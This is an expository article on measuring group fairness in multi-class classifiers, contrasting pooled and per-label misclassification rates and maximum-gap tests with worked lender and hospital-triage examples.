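# Overall misclassification rate as a measure of group fairness in multi-class classifiers

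## Multi-class classifiers, groups and the standard fairness criteria

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case one of a fixed set of labels. Nowadays it is usually a machine-learning model trained on past cases. A binary classifier chooses between two labels, such as "will repay" and "will default". A multi-class classifier chooses among three or more, such as "routine", "urgent" and "emergency" for hospital patients. *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of hiring software that rated candidates from one to five stars and favoured men for technical jobs.

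A classifier that makes decisions about people can work better for one group than for another. Group fairness criteria limit how much some statistic of the classifier may differ between groups. The overall misclassification rate, the share of people who receive a wrong label, is one such statistic. Researchers most often use demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, the three criteria that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*. Most early work on these criteria dealt with binary decisions.

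### A lender with three outcomes

Suppose a lender uses a classifier to answer each loan application with a full loan, a small loan or a refusal. The lender tests it on 3,000 past applicants, 1,000 women and 2,000 men, and knows whether each could have repaid a full loan, only a small loan, or neither. The right answer for an applicant is the true label, Y, and the classifier's answer is the prediction, Ŷ. The prediction is correct when Ŷ = Y. The definitions below treat the recorded true labels as correct, although the records may contain errors.

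The letter A stands for the group. Here it has two values, but it can have more, and a group can also be a combination of attributes. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) treats every combination as a separate group, so two sexes and three ethnic categories make six groups.

The base rate of a label in a group is the share of the group that has that true label. In this invented example, 20% of the women could repay a full loan, 30% only a small one and 50% neither. Among the men the base rates are 50%, 30% and 20%.

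The rest of the notation is conditional probability, which is a share within a restricted set of people. P(Ŷ = full | A = women, Y = full) is the share of women able to repay a full loan who are given one by the classifier. The bar is read as "given". If 200 women could repay a full loan and 140 of them get it, the probability is 140/200, or 0.70. Swapping Ŷ and Y gives a different probability. P(Y = full | A = women, Ŷ = full) is the share of women given a full loan who can repay it. If the classifier gives full loans to 195 women in all, this is 140/195, or about 0.72.

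### Building a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table for one group that sets true labels against predictions. To build it, the lender counts the women in each combination:

| True label (women) | Predicted full loan | Predicted small loan | Predicted refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 140 | 40 | 20 | 200 |
| Small loan | 30 | 210 | 60 | 300 |
| Refusal | 25 | 75 | 400 | 500 |
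| Total | 195 | 325 | 480 | 1,000 |

The diagonal, from 140 to 400, holds the correct answers, and every other cell holds one kind of mistake. For example, sixty women could have repaid a small loan but got no loan.

Raw counts are awkward to compare, because the groups differ in size and in base rates. The lender therefore divides each cell by the total of its row. Each row then sums to one and gives the distribution of answers among people with the same true label. With the men's table treated in the same way, the two groups stand side by side:

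| True label | Group | Predicted full loan | Predicted small loan | Predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | Women | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Full loan | Men | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Small loan | Women | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Small loan | Men | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | Women | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | Men | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Authors lay this table out in different ways, which often causes confusion. Rouzot, Ferry and Huguet (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Scoring Systems for Multi-Class Classification*, leave the entries as counts. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022), in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification*, normalise by row, as here. Zhang and colleagues divide by the size of the whole group, so all the cells sum to one. The women's first cell would then be 0.14, and dividing it by the base rate of 0.20 gives the row-normalised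 value of 0.70. Grazioso and colleagues put the true labels in the columns.

Row normalisation removes the base rates from the table, but they come back as soon as one looks at how many people get each answer. For any group a and label j,

P(Ŷ = j | A = a) = Σₖ P(Y = k | A = a) × P(Ŷ = j | A = a, Y = k).

For women and full loans this is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.195, which matches the 195 women in the first table. For men it is 0.42. Sabato and colleagues use this identity when an auditor cannot see the matrices, because published base rates and prediction shares limit what the matrices could be.

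### The three criteria defined

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when, for every label j and every pair of groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = j | A = a) = P(Ŷ = j | A = b).

The lender must give full loans, small loans and refusals to the same proportions of women and men, regardless of what the applicants could repay. The lender in the example doesn't meet this requirement, since it gives full loans to 19.5% of women and 42% of men.

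Multi-class equal opportunity holds when, for every label k and every pair of groups,

P(Ŷ = k | A = a, Y = k) = P(Ŷ = k | A = b, Y = k).

Among applicants for whom a given answer is right, the lender must give that answer to women as often as to men. *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) defines this condition as requiring the groups' matrices to have the same diagonal. The example meets it because the diagonal is 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80 for both sexes. Grazioso and colleagues call the condition "diagonal equality". Rouzot and colleagues give "overall accuracy" as another name for it, although a group's accuracy normally means the share of all its members whom the classifier classifies correctly.

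Equalized odds holds when, for every pair of labels j and k and every pair of groups,

P(Ŷ = j | A = a, Y = k) = P(Ŷ = j | A = b, Y = k).

Among applicants with the same true label, the lender must give each answer, right or wrong, to women and men at the same rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* as "Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y". They noted that this wording covers targets with many classes, though most of the paper is about the binary case. Sabato and colleagues' multi-class version requires the groups to have the same confusion matrix. The lender fails this requirement because 20% of the women who could repay a small loan are refused and 10% get a full loan, while among such men these shares are reversed.

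Equalized odds implies multi-class equal opportunity, because identical matrices have identical diagonals. The example shows that the converse is false. Demographic parity is a separate requirement that can fail even when both of these hold. If the lender changed its classifier so that the men's matrix matched the women's exactly, equalized odds would hold, but 39% of men would get a full loan compared with 19.5% of women, purely because the base rates differ.

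In all three definitions the equality is exact. Real classifiers rarely achieve that, so designers usually accept a difference up to some tolerance ε.

### What changes with a third outcome

The binary version of equal opportunity is narrower than the multi-class one. Hardt and colleagues tied it to a single "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan or gaining admission to a college. They coded that outcome as 1 and required only that

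P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = 1).

People who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in either group, but the condition doesn't restrict how the lender treats those who would default.

With more than two outcomes, it is no longer obvious which label should be treated as 1. A small loan is better than a refusal and worse than a full loan. Putzel and Lee describe a college deciding which of its accepted applicants join the honours programme, which get a scholarship and which simply enrol; every outcome is favourable. In hospital triage, the best label for a patient is the correct one. One could still pick a label and compare groups on that label alone. Sabato and colleagues consider this for equalized odds but reject it because it gives the chosen label a special status. The choice does not matter in the binary case, because the definition treats the two labels symmetrically.

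The number of labels also affects how a classifier can be wrong, since with two labels each true label has only one possible wrong prediction. The chance of predicting 0 is one minus the chance of predicting 1, so a single number fixes each row of the matrix. This is why demographic parity for two groups reduces to a single condition when there are two labels, as Denis and colleagues show. With K labels, each row has K − 1 free numbers and the matrix has K(K − 1), which is two for a binary classifier and six for the lender. Dentcheva and Tian (2026) point out in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* that the terms "false positive" and "false negative" also have no direct multi-class counterpart.

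Some wrong labels can also be much worse than others. Putzel and Lee describe a model that predicts when an offender will commit another crime: within one year, two years, three years or never. Predicting three years is a much worse mistake when the truth is one year than when it is two. The lender can likewise misclassify small-loan applicants in either direction, and getting too much credit harms them differently from getting none.

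For a classifier with only two labels, multi-class equal opportunity requires the diagonal entries in both rows to be equal across groups. Each diagonal entry determines the other entry in its row, so the groups' whole matrices must match, which is equalized odds. The multi-class criterion therefore does not reduce to the binary criterion of the same name. Grazioso and colleagues list binary equal opportunity as "not generalizable" and prefer a new name for the multi-class condition.

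Researchers have adapted the binary definitions to multiple classes in several ways. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) treats each label in turn as the positive one, which leads to the condition on diagonals above. Rouzot and colleagues apply the criteria only to "sensitive labels", which the designer chooses because those outcomes have a large effect on people's lives. For example, a lender might choose only the label for refusing a loan.

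A cruder method is one-versus-rest, in which an auditor merges all the labels but one and applies the ordinary binary definitions. Grazioso and colleagues object that this hides differences among the merged labels. In the lender's figures, for example, a test of "full loan" against "everything else" counts a refusal to someone who could repay a small loan as correct, because both the true label and the prediction fall into "everything else". The test therefore leaves out the errors made on the 60 women who were wrongly refused a small loan. A separate test of "refusal" against the rest would count these errors, but it would pool them with those made on the 20 women who could have repaid a full loan and were refused.

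### Group averages and individual treatment

These criteria all compare averages. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of true label, prediction and group, so that nothing else about a person affects it.

Suppose two women have the same income, savings and repayment history, and both would repay a full loan, but the classifier gives the loan to one and refuses the other. Swapping their outcomes changes no cell in the women's confusion matrix, so no group criterion can detect which of them got the loan, or that two such similar people were treated differently. Demographic parity is unaffected even when the two women have different true labels, because the lender could move a loan from a woman who would repay it to one who would not without changing the proportion of women who receive each decision.

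Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made this complaint against statistical parity in particular. One of their examples is a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority, meets its quota, and later points to their poor results to justify turning the group away. They proposed a condition on individuals instead. Let M(x) be the probabilities with which a classifier gives person x each outcome, and let d(x, y) be a number between 0 and 1 for how different two people are with respect to the task. The classifier is fair if, for every pair,

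D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is a distance between probability distributions. With the statistical distance that they take as one option for D, two applicants at a distance of 0.05 could differ by at most five percentage points in their chance of a refusal.

Neither this condition nor parity between groups guarantees the other. Dwork and colleagues show that treating similar people similarly ensures equal outcomes across two groups only when the groups are close under the similarity measure d. The condition also requires someone to supply d, and Dwork and colleagues count justifying it among the hardest parts of their approach. By contrast, a group criterion needs only the true labels, the predictions and the group memberships.

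## Two definitions of the overall misclassification rate

Researchers use the name "overall misclassification rate" for two different quantities. The pooled misclassification rate is the share of a whole group to whom the classifier gives a wrong label:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a).

The per-label misclassification rate is the share who get a wrong label among those members of the group whose true label is k:

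e(a,k) = P(Ŷ ≠ k | A = a, Y = k).

Each group has one pooled rate and K per-label rates. The lender in the earlier example misclassifies 250 of its 1,000 women and 560 of its 2,000 men, so the pooled rates are 0.25 and 0.28. The per-label rates are the same for both sexes: 0.30 for applicants who could repay a full loan, 0.30 for those who could repay only a small one, and 0.20 for those who could repay neither. An auditor would therefore find a gap of three percentage points when comparing pooled rates but no gap when comparing per-label rates.

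### The pooled rate in binary classification

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) defined the pooled rate as one of five error rates for binary classifiers. It introduced a notion of unfairness called "disparate mistreatment", which occurs when misclassification rates differ between groups. Disparate mistreatment has several versions because there are several ways to count mistakes.

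They illustrate the idea with invented classifiers that decide which pedestrians the police should stop on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. There are three men and three women, and two people of each sex are armed. One classifier stops all three men. It also stops two of the women, one armed and one unarmed, and misses the other armed woman. Its five error rates are:

| Error rate | Who counts in the denominator | What counts as a mistake | Men | Women |
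|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification rate | Everyone in the group | Any wrong decision | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| False negative rate | Armed people | Not stopping them | 0/2 | 1/2 |
| False positive rate | Unarmed people | Stopping them | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| False discovery rate | People the classifier stops | They are unarmed | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| False omission rate | People the classifier lets pass | They are armed | No one let pass | 1/1 |

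The false negative and false positive rates are calculated among people with the same true label, and the false discovery and false omission rates among people with the same prediction. Only the overall misclassification rate is calculated over the whole group. On these figures, the classifier is fair by the false positive rate but not by the false negative rate or the overall misclassification rate.

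Two groups can have equal misclassification rates even when both rates are high. In the example, the only classifier that Zafar and colleagues count as free of disparate mistreatment misclassifies two of the three men and two of the three women.

Later work on binary classifiers kept the pooled meaning. In *Toward a Fairness-Aware Scoring System for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) require "the same error rate among different groups" and apply this condition to every pair of groups.

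### How the name came to cover the per-label rate

The pooled definition applies unchanged to any number of labels, because a prediction is still either right or wrong. Ye and Xie (2020) extended it to K labels in this way in *Unbiased Subdata Selection for Fair Classification*, which builds fairness measures into the training of several kinds of classifier. They credit the overall misclassification rate to Zafar's group.

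Their formula uses a variable zᵢ that equals 1 if the classifier labels person i correctly and 0 if it does not. With two groups, D₊ and D₋, the measure is

| Σ zᵢ / |D₊| − Σ zᵢ / |D₋| |,

where the first sum runs over the members of D₊ and the second over the members of D₋. Read literally, this compares the shares of correct answers, although Ye and Xie describe it as a difference between misclassification rates. The result is the same either way. If the groups' accuracies are p and q, then their pooled misclassification rates are 1 − p and 1 − q, and both pairs differ by |p − q|.

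In the multi-class version, the variable indicates whether the classifier chose person i's true label from the K labels. The denominator is still the size of the whole group. Ye and Xie therefore use the pooled rate for both binary and multi-class problems, and they never separate people by true label when calculating it.

Rouzot and colleagues give a different multi-class definition. They list fairness measures for binary classifiers and then for multi-class ones. In the binary list, "overall misclassification rate" is the pooled rate. In the multi-class list, the same name stands for the condition that

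P(Ŷ ≠ k | A = a, Y = k)

is equal inside and outside a protected group, for every label k. That is the per-label rate. They credit both entries to Ye and Xie, whose formulas support only the pooled one.

The per-label rate does not extend the pooled rate, although Rouzot and colleagues describe most of their multi-class measures as straightforward extensions of the binary ones. An extension should reduce to the original when K = 2, but with two labels the per-label condition is two requirements, one for each true label, while the pooled condition is one.

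They also give "max loss discrepancy" as an alternative name. If a wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1 and a correct one as 0, the average loss in any set of people is the share misclassified. A discrepancy is a difference between two such averages. The set can be a whole group or only its members with one true label, so the name could refer to either rate.

Grazioso and colleagues (2026) also use the per-label definition, which they call the multi-class overall misclassification rate and attribute to Rouzot and colleagues. For the same lender, this definition gives a gap of zero and Ye and Xie's gives a gap of 0.03, although both measures have the same name.

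### Base rates link the two definitions

The pooled rate follows from the per-label rates once the base rates are known. Write π(a,k) for the base rate P(Y = k | A = a). Every misclassified member of group a has exactly one true label, so the misclassified share of the group is the sum of the shares contributed by each label:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) = Σₖ P(Y = k | A = a) × P(Ŷ ≠ k | A = a, Y = k) = Σₖ π(a,k) e(a,k).

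The base rates sum to one, so the pooled rate is a weighted average of the per-label rates and lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Two groups can differ in this average because the classifier has different per-label rates for them or because their base rates weight the same per-label rates differently.

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to sort patients into routine, urgent and emergency cases. It misclassifies 5% of routine cases, 25% of urgent ones and 25% of emergencies, and these rates are the same for younger and older patients. Most of the younger patients are routine cases, and most of the older ones are not. For 1,000 patients in each group, the invented figures are:

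| True label | Per-label rate, both groups | Younger patients | Misclassified | Older patients | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.05 | 800 | 40 | 200 | 10 |
| Urgent | 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 400 | 100 |
| Emergency | 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 400 | 100 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 210 |

The pooled rate is 0.09 for younger patients and 0.21 for older patients, but older and younger patients with an urgent condition run the same risk of a wrong label. The whole gap arises because a larger share of the older patients are difficult cases.

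The comparison can even reverse. Suppose the hospital improved the classifier for older patients only, and it then misclassified 4% of their routine cases and 20% of their urgent cases and emergencies. Older patients would have a lower error rate than younger patients on every label, but their pooled rate would be 0.168, still above the younger patients' 0.09.

A second example has the opposite result. Let women and men have the same base rates, with half of the patients routine, a quarter urgent and a quarter emergencies. The classifier now has different per-label rates for the two sexes:

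| True label | Patients of each sex | Per-label rate, women | Misclassified women | Per-label rate, men | Misclassified men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 0.10 | 50 | 0.20 | 100 |
| Urgent | 250 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Emergency | 250 | 0.20 | 50 | 0.10 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 150 | | 150 |

Both pooled rates are 0.15, but the classifier mislabels women with emergencies twice as often as men with emergencies. The extra mistakes about men are in routine cases. Equal pooled rates therefore do not imply equal per-label rates, and the comparison of younger and older patients shows that the converse is also false.

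Adding and subtracting the same term splits the gap between any two groups a and b into two parts:

Σₖ π(a,k) e(a,k) − Σₖ π(b,k) e(b,k) = Σₖ π(a,k) [e(a,k) − e(b,k)] + Σₖ [π(a,k) − π(b,k)] e(b,k).

The sum containing e(a,k) − e(b,k) is the part due to different error rates, and the sum containing π(a,k) − π(b,k) is the part due to different base rates. When younger and older patients have equal per-label error rates, the error part is zero and the base-rate part is −0.12. For women and men, both parts are zero. The error part is zero because the −0.05 from routine cases cancels the 0.025 from each of the other labels.

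When both parts are present, the split depends on which group's base rates are used as weights. In the hospital with the improved classifier for older patients, the error part is 0.018 with the younger patients' base rates, as in the formula, and 0.042 with the older patients' base rates. An auditor who reports how much of a gap comes from base rates therefore has to say which weights they used.

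One can also bound how large a pooled gap base rates alone can produce. Let two groups have the same per-label rates, and let d be half the sum of the absolute differences between their base rates, which is the share of one group that would have to change true label to match the other. Then the pooled gap is at most

d × (largest per-label rate − smallest per-label rate).

This holds because labels more common in one group add at most d times the largest rate to the gap, and labels more common in the other subtract at least d times the smallest. For younger and older patients with equal per-label rates, d is 0.6 and the largest and smallest rates differ by 0.20, so the limit is 0.12, which equals the actual gap. For the lender, d is 0.3 and the rates differ by at most 0.10, which gives the 0.03 found above. Equal per-label rates thus guarantee equal pooled rates if the groups have identical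 base rates, or if the classifier has the same error rate on every label.

The two kinds of gap also come apart in real data. Yang and colleagues tested five medical scoring systems that predict whether patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will die in hospital. They compared men and women in the pooled misclassification rate and in the false negative rate, which here is the per-label rate for patients who died:

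| Scoring system | Gap in pooled rate (percentage points) | Gap in false negative rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SAPS II | 2.35 | 11.35 |
| LODS | 1.11 | 7.72 |
| SOFA | 0.81 | 3.51 |
| qSOFA | 0.52 | 5.30 |
| SIRS | 4.09 | 10.31 |

The pooled gap is smaller than the gap among patients who died for every system, and for qSOFA it is about a tenth as large. The pooled rate also counts errors for patients who survived, which can dilute or offset a difference among those who died. The ranking of the systems also depends on the definition, since SIRS has the largest pooled gap but SAPS II has the largest gap among patients who died.

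### Equal per-label rates and equal opportunity are the same condition

Among the members of group a with true label k, the classifier either predicts k or predicts something else. The two shares sum to one, so

e(a,k) = 1 − P(Ŷ = k | A = a, Y = k).

For two groups a and b, subtraction gives

e(a,k) − e(b,k) = P(Ŷ = k | A = b, Y = k) − P(Ŷ = k | A = a, Y = k).

The left side is zero exactly when the right side is. Requiring groups to have equal misclassification rates for every label is therefore the same as multi-class equal opportunity, which requires equal rates of correct classification for every label. Rouzot and colleagues leave the overall misclassification rate out of their method because balancing a class's true positive rate also balances its false negative rate.

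The identity also covers approximate equality. The two differences have the same absolute size, so a classifier that satisfies one condition within a tolerance ε satisfies the other within the same ε, and using both as constraints is redundant.

This holds for differences but not for ratios. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 98% of one group's emergencies and 96% of another's. The ratio of the correct shares is about 0.98, which is close to equality, but the error rates are 2% and 4%, a ratio of 2. An auditor who sets a limit on ratios must therefore choose whether to compare correct shares or error rates.

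Because of the equivalence, work on the per-label rate often appears under another name, so a search for only "misclassification rate" would miss the following two papers. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) defines equal opportunity for many classes and groups as equal true positive rates for each class, which also means equal per-label misclassification rates. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) takes its list of multi-class criteria from Rouzot and colleagues and includes equal opportunity but has no separate entry for misclassification.

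### With two labels, the condition becomes equalized odds

With only two labels, multi-class equal opportunity and equal per-label rates are both equivalent to equalized odds. If the labels are 1 and 0, e(a,1) is the false negative rate and e(a,0) is the false positive rate. Zafar and colleagues define both of these rates separately from what they call the overall misclassification rate.

The pooled rate remains a separate condition even with two labels. If equalized odds holds, the error part of the gap disappears and the base-rate part simplifies to

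[π(a,1) − π(b,1)] × (false negative rate − false positive rate).

Suppose 50% of one group and 30% of another are true 1s, and the classifier has a false negative rate of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.10 for both groups. The pooled misclassification rates are then 0.20 and 0.16. This gap of 0.04 would be zero only if the groups had the same base rate or the false negative and false positive rates were equal.

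With three or more labels, equal per-label rates are a weaker condition than equalized odds, and the lender's classifier satisfies the first but not the second. For two groups and K labels, the pooled definition requires one equality, the per-label definition requires K, and equalized odds requires K(K − 1). These numbers are 1, 2 and 2 for a binary classifier, 1, 3 and 6 for the lender's three-label classifier, and 1, 10 and 90 for a classifier with ten labels.

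An experiment on binary data therefore cannot show how a per-label misclassification constraint differs from equalized odds.

### Accuracy parity, diagonal equality and other names

Each misclassification condition has a counterpart that counts correct answers, and authors have named these counterparts independently. For equal pooled misclassification rates, the counterpart is equal accuracy. *Few-Shot Fairness* (2024) calls this "overall accuracy equality" in the binary case, where accuracy is the number of true positives and true negatives divided by the size of the group. Zhang and colleagues apply the same name to K labels, comparing each group's accuracy with that of the whole population. Grazioso and colleagues prefer "equal accuracy" and list "accuracy parity" as a synonym.

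A rate called "overall" is not necessarily pooled. Rouzot and colleagues call the per-label condition both "overall misclassification rate" and "overall accuracy". Grazioso and colleagues chose the name "diagonal equality" to end this confusion, because it shows which cells of the confusion matrices must match.

Their treatment of the per-label misclassification rate is less clear. They note that it is the complement of diagonal equality, but they classify it as a partial version of "off-diagonal equality", which requires every wrong cell to match across groups. For example, the lender must refuse the same share of women and men who could repay a small loan. Since each row of a normalised matrix sums to one, matching all the wrong cells also forces the correct cell to match. Off-diagonal equality is therefore equivalent to equalized odds, as Grazioso and colleagues prove. The per-label rate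 only adds up the wrong cells in each row, so its equality across groups is equivalent to diagonal equality.

One further formula shares a name with accuracy parity but measures something else. According to Grazioso and colleagues, Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *Toward a Responsible Fairness Analysis*, define "overall accuracy equality" as the requirement that

Σₖ P(Y = k | A = a, Ŷ = k)

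be equal across groups. Each term is a precision, meaning the share of people with prediction k whose true label really is k. The formula thus conditions on the prediction, as the false discovery rate does, and it adds the precisions without weighting them. With K labels the sum can be as high as K, so it isn't a share of anyone.

To recover a group's accuracy, one must weight each precision by how often the classifier makes that prediction:

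P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) = Σₖ P(Ŷ = k | A = a) × P(Y = k | A = a, Ŷ = k).

Without the weights, groups with the same accuracy can have very different sums. Suppose a classifier assigns three labels to 40%, 30% and 30% of one group, with a precision of 0.8 for each label. In another group, it assigns them to 80%, 10% and 10%, with precisions of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The accuracy is 0.80 in both groups, but the precisions sum to 2.4 in the first and 1.7 in the second, because the rare predictions count as much as the common one.

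| What must be equal across groups | Condition on | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| P(Ŷ ≠ Y), or equivalently P(Ŷ = Y) | Group | Overall misclassification rate; accuracy parity; equal accuracy; overall accuracy equality |
| P(Ŷ ≠ k), or equivalently P(Ŷ = k), for every k | Group and true label k | Overall misclassification rate; max loss discrepancy; multi-class equal opportunity; overall accuracy; diagonal equality |
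| P(Ŷ = j) for every j and k | Group and true label k | Equalized odds; equivalent to off-diagonal equality |
| Sum over k of P(Y = k) | Group and prediction k | Overall accuracy equality |

Anyone who reports a misclassification rate should therefore state the conditioning, either as a formula or by saying who is in the denominator. "The overall misclassification rate for men" is ambiguous, but "the lender misclassified 28% of men" and "the lender misclassified 30% of the men who could have repaid a full loan" are both clear.

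Publishing the per-label rates, with the number of people each rate is based on, is better still because readers can then compute the pooled rate themselves. They can't recover the per-label rates from a pooled rate of 0.15, even with a full set of base rates, because that gives them one equation for K unknowns. The per-label rates for women and for men in the hospital example are two of its many solutions.

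## The maximum gap across groups as a fairness test

With three groups and three labels, there are nine per-label misclassification rates, and with ten of each there are a hundred. The maximum gap reduces them to a single number, the largest difference between any two groups. An auditor can then compare that number with a tolerance ε.

### Computing the gap

The auditor needs a set of test cases with each person's group, true label and prediction. The test has four steps:

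1. For each group a and true label k, divide the number of people the classifier gets wrong by the number of people in that cell. This estimates e(a,k).
2. For each label, subtract the lowest group's rate from the highest group's rate.
3. Take the largest of these differences over all the labels.
4. Pass the classifier if the result is at most ε, and fail it otherwise.

As a formula, the classifier passes if

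max over k, a and b of |e(a,k) − e(b,k)| ≤ ε.

Grazioso and colleagues apply this kind of maximum to every criterion in their taxonomy. For equalized odds, they also take the maximum over the predicted labels, so it covers every cell of the confusion matrices.

The pooled version has no labels to run over. The auditor computes P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) for each group and subtracts the lowest from the highest. Yang and colleagues write the pooled condition as a separate limit for every pair of groups:

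|P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = a) − P(Ŷ ≠ Y | A = b)| ≤ δ.

Requiring the maximum gap in misclassification rate across groups to be at most δ is the same test as requiring every pairwise difference to be at most ε, with δ in place of ε. The largest difference is at most δ exactly when all the differences are. Ten groups form 45 pairs, but only the highest and lowest rates affect the result.

Suppose a hospital audits its triage classifier on 3,500 patients in three age groups, with a tolerance of 0.10. Each cell of this invented example gives the number of misclassified patients, the number of patients and the rate:

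| True label | Under 40 | 40 to 69 | 70 and over | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 84/600 = 0.14 | 110/1,000 = 0.11 | 22/200 = 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Urgent | 44/200 = 0.22 | 100/500 = 0.20 | 54/200 = 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Emergency | 22/200 = 0.11 | 50/500 = 0.10 | 24/100 = 0.24 | 0.14 |
| All patients (pooled) | 150/1,000 = 0.15 | 260/2,000 = 0.13 | 100/500 = 0.20 | 0.07 |

The maximum gap is 0.14, between emergency patients aged 40 to 69 and those aged 70 and over, so the classifier fails. It would pass the pooled test, because emergencies make up only a fifth of the oldest group and the classifier does well on that group's routine cases.

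### Other ways to reduce the rates to one figure

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the maximum gap. On the hospital's data they give very different numbers:

| Measure | Value for the triage classifier |
|---|---|
| Largest gap between two groups, over all labels | 0.14 |
| Largest deviation from the population rate, over all labels | 0.12 |
| Largest gap for each label, averaged over the labels | 0.08 |
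| Largest gap on routine and urgent cases only | 0.07 |
| Largest pooled deviation from the population rate, multiplied by the group's share of patients | 0.009 |

Only the top two exceed the tolerance of 0.10.

A deviation from the population rate is usually smaller than a gap between groups. The population rate lies between the highest and lowest group rates, so the largest deviation is at least half the gap between those two rates and at most equal to it. A large group also pulls the population rate towards its own rate, so it deviates little from it. An auditor who switches between the two measures should not keep the same ε.

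Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, use a relative deviation. For pooled accuracy they require

|P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) / P(Ŷ = Y) − 1| ≤ α

for every group, where α is the tolerance. The hospital's classifier is right for 80% of the oldest patients and 85.4% of all patients, a relative deviation of 6%. As with other ratios, comparing error rates instead gives a different answer: 20% against 14.6% is a deviation of 37%.

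Dentcheva and Tian report that some researchers average the gaps over labels. The average shows whether gaps are widespread, but a severe gap on one label affects it less as the number of labels grows. With ten labels, a gap of 0.50 on one and none on the others averages 0.05. The maximum would be 0.50 whether the gap affected one label or all ten, so it doesn't show how widespread the gaps are.

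The maximum gap also depends on only two groups. Dentcheva and Tian criticise ratios of the lowest rate to the highest for this reason, and the same criticism applies to differences. Four groups with error rates of 0.10, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.24 have the same maximum gap as four groups with rates of 0.10, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.24. Dentcheva and Tian therefore add the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics that uses the differences between all pairs of groups. It is 0.15 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

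Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019), in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, multiply each group's deviation by a weight w(g) before taking the maximum:

max over g of w(g) × |E[loss | g] − E[loss]|.

If each mistake has a loss of 1, the expected losses are pooled misclassification rates. One option is to weight each group by its share of the population raised to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 1, the hospital's figure comes from patients aged 40 to 69, who have the lowest error rate but make up 57% of the patients. With a power of 1/2, it comes from the oldest group.

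Weighting groups by size gives small groups less protection. A weighted figure of 0.1 with a power of 1 limits a group with half the population to a deviation of 0.2. For a group with a tenth of the population, the limit is 1, which no deviation can exceed. Khani and colleagues accept this because they consider every definable group, and they prove that equal weights on all of them make the maximum impossible to estimate from a finite sample. An auditor with a short list of groups doesn't face that problem.

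Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, criticise a similar measure from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) for weighting each group's gap by the group's size. With a tolerance of 0.01, a classifier could misclassify every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population and still pass. The weights also discourage data collection, because an organisation can look fairer by collecting less data about a group. If accuracy is 15% in one group and 85% overall, the weighted gap is 0.007 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 0.14 when it makes up 20%.

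Rouzot and colleagues apply the test only to "sensitive labels", arguing that constraints on the other labels may be unnecessary and can harm performance. In one of their examples, a classifier sorts customers into four categories, A to D. Only A is sensitive, and the tolerance is 0.01. The gap between women and everyone else on A is 0.0057, which is within the tolerance, but the gaps on B, C and D could be any size without affecting the result. The choice of labels can therefore decide the outcome. The hospital fails the test if emergencies are on its list of sensitive labels but passes otherwise, so it should settle the list before looking at the rates.

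Rouzot and colleagues also compare one protected group with everyone else, which can understate a gap when there are several groups. If three equally large groups have error rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the maximum gap is 0.20, but no group differs from the rest combined by more than 0.15.

### Sampling error and small cells

An auditor estimates each group's misclassification rate from a sample, and chance alone makes the estimates differ between groups. The maximum gap is the largest of these differences, so its estimate tends to be too high.

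If a classifier's true error rate is 0.20 for every group and label, and it is tested on four groups with 20 people per label in each group, each estimated rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 0.09. For a given label, the highest and lowest of the four estimates differ by about 0.18 on average, even though the classifier treats the groups alike. With three labels, the largest gap averages about 0.25. If the tolerance is 0.10, this classifier has a 25% chance of passing on a given label and less than a 2% chance of passing on all three.

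The gap due to chance shrinks only with the square root of the cell size. To reduce the expected gap on one label from 0.18 to 0.02, the auditor would need about 1,700 people per cell.

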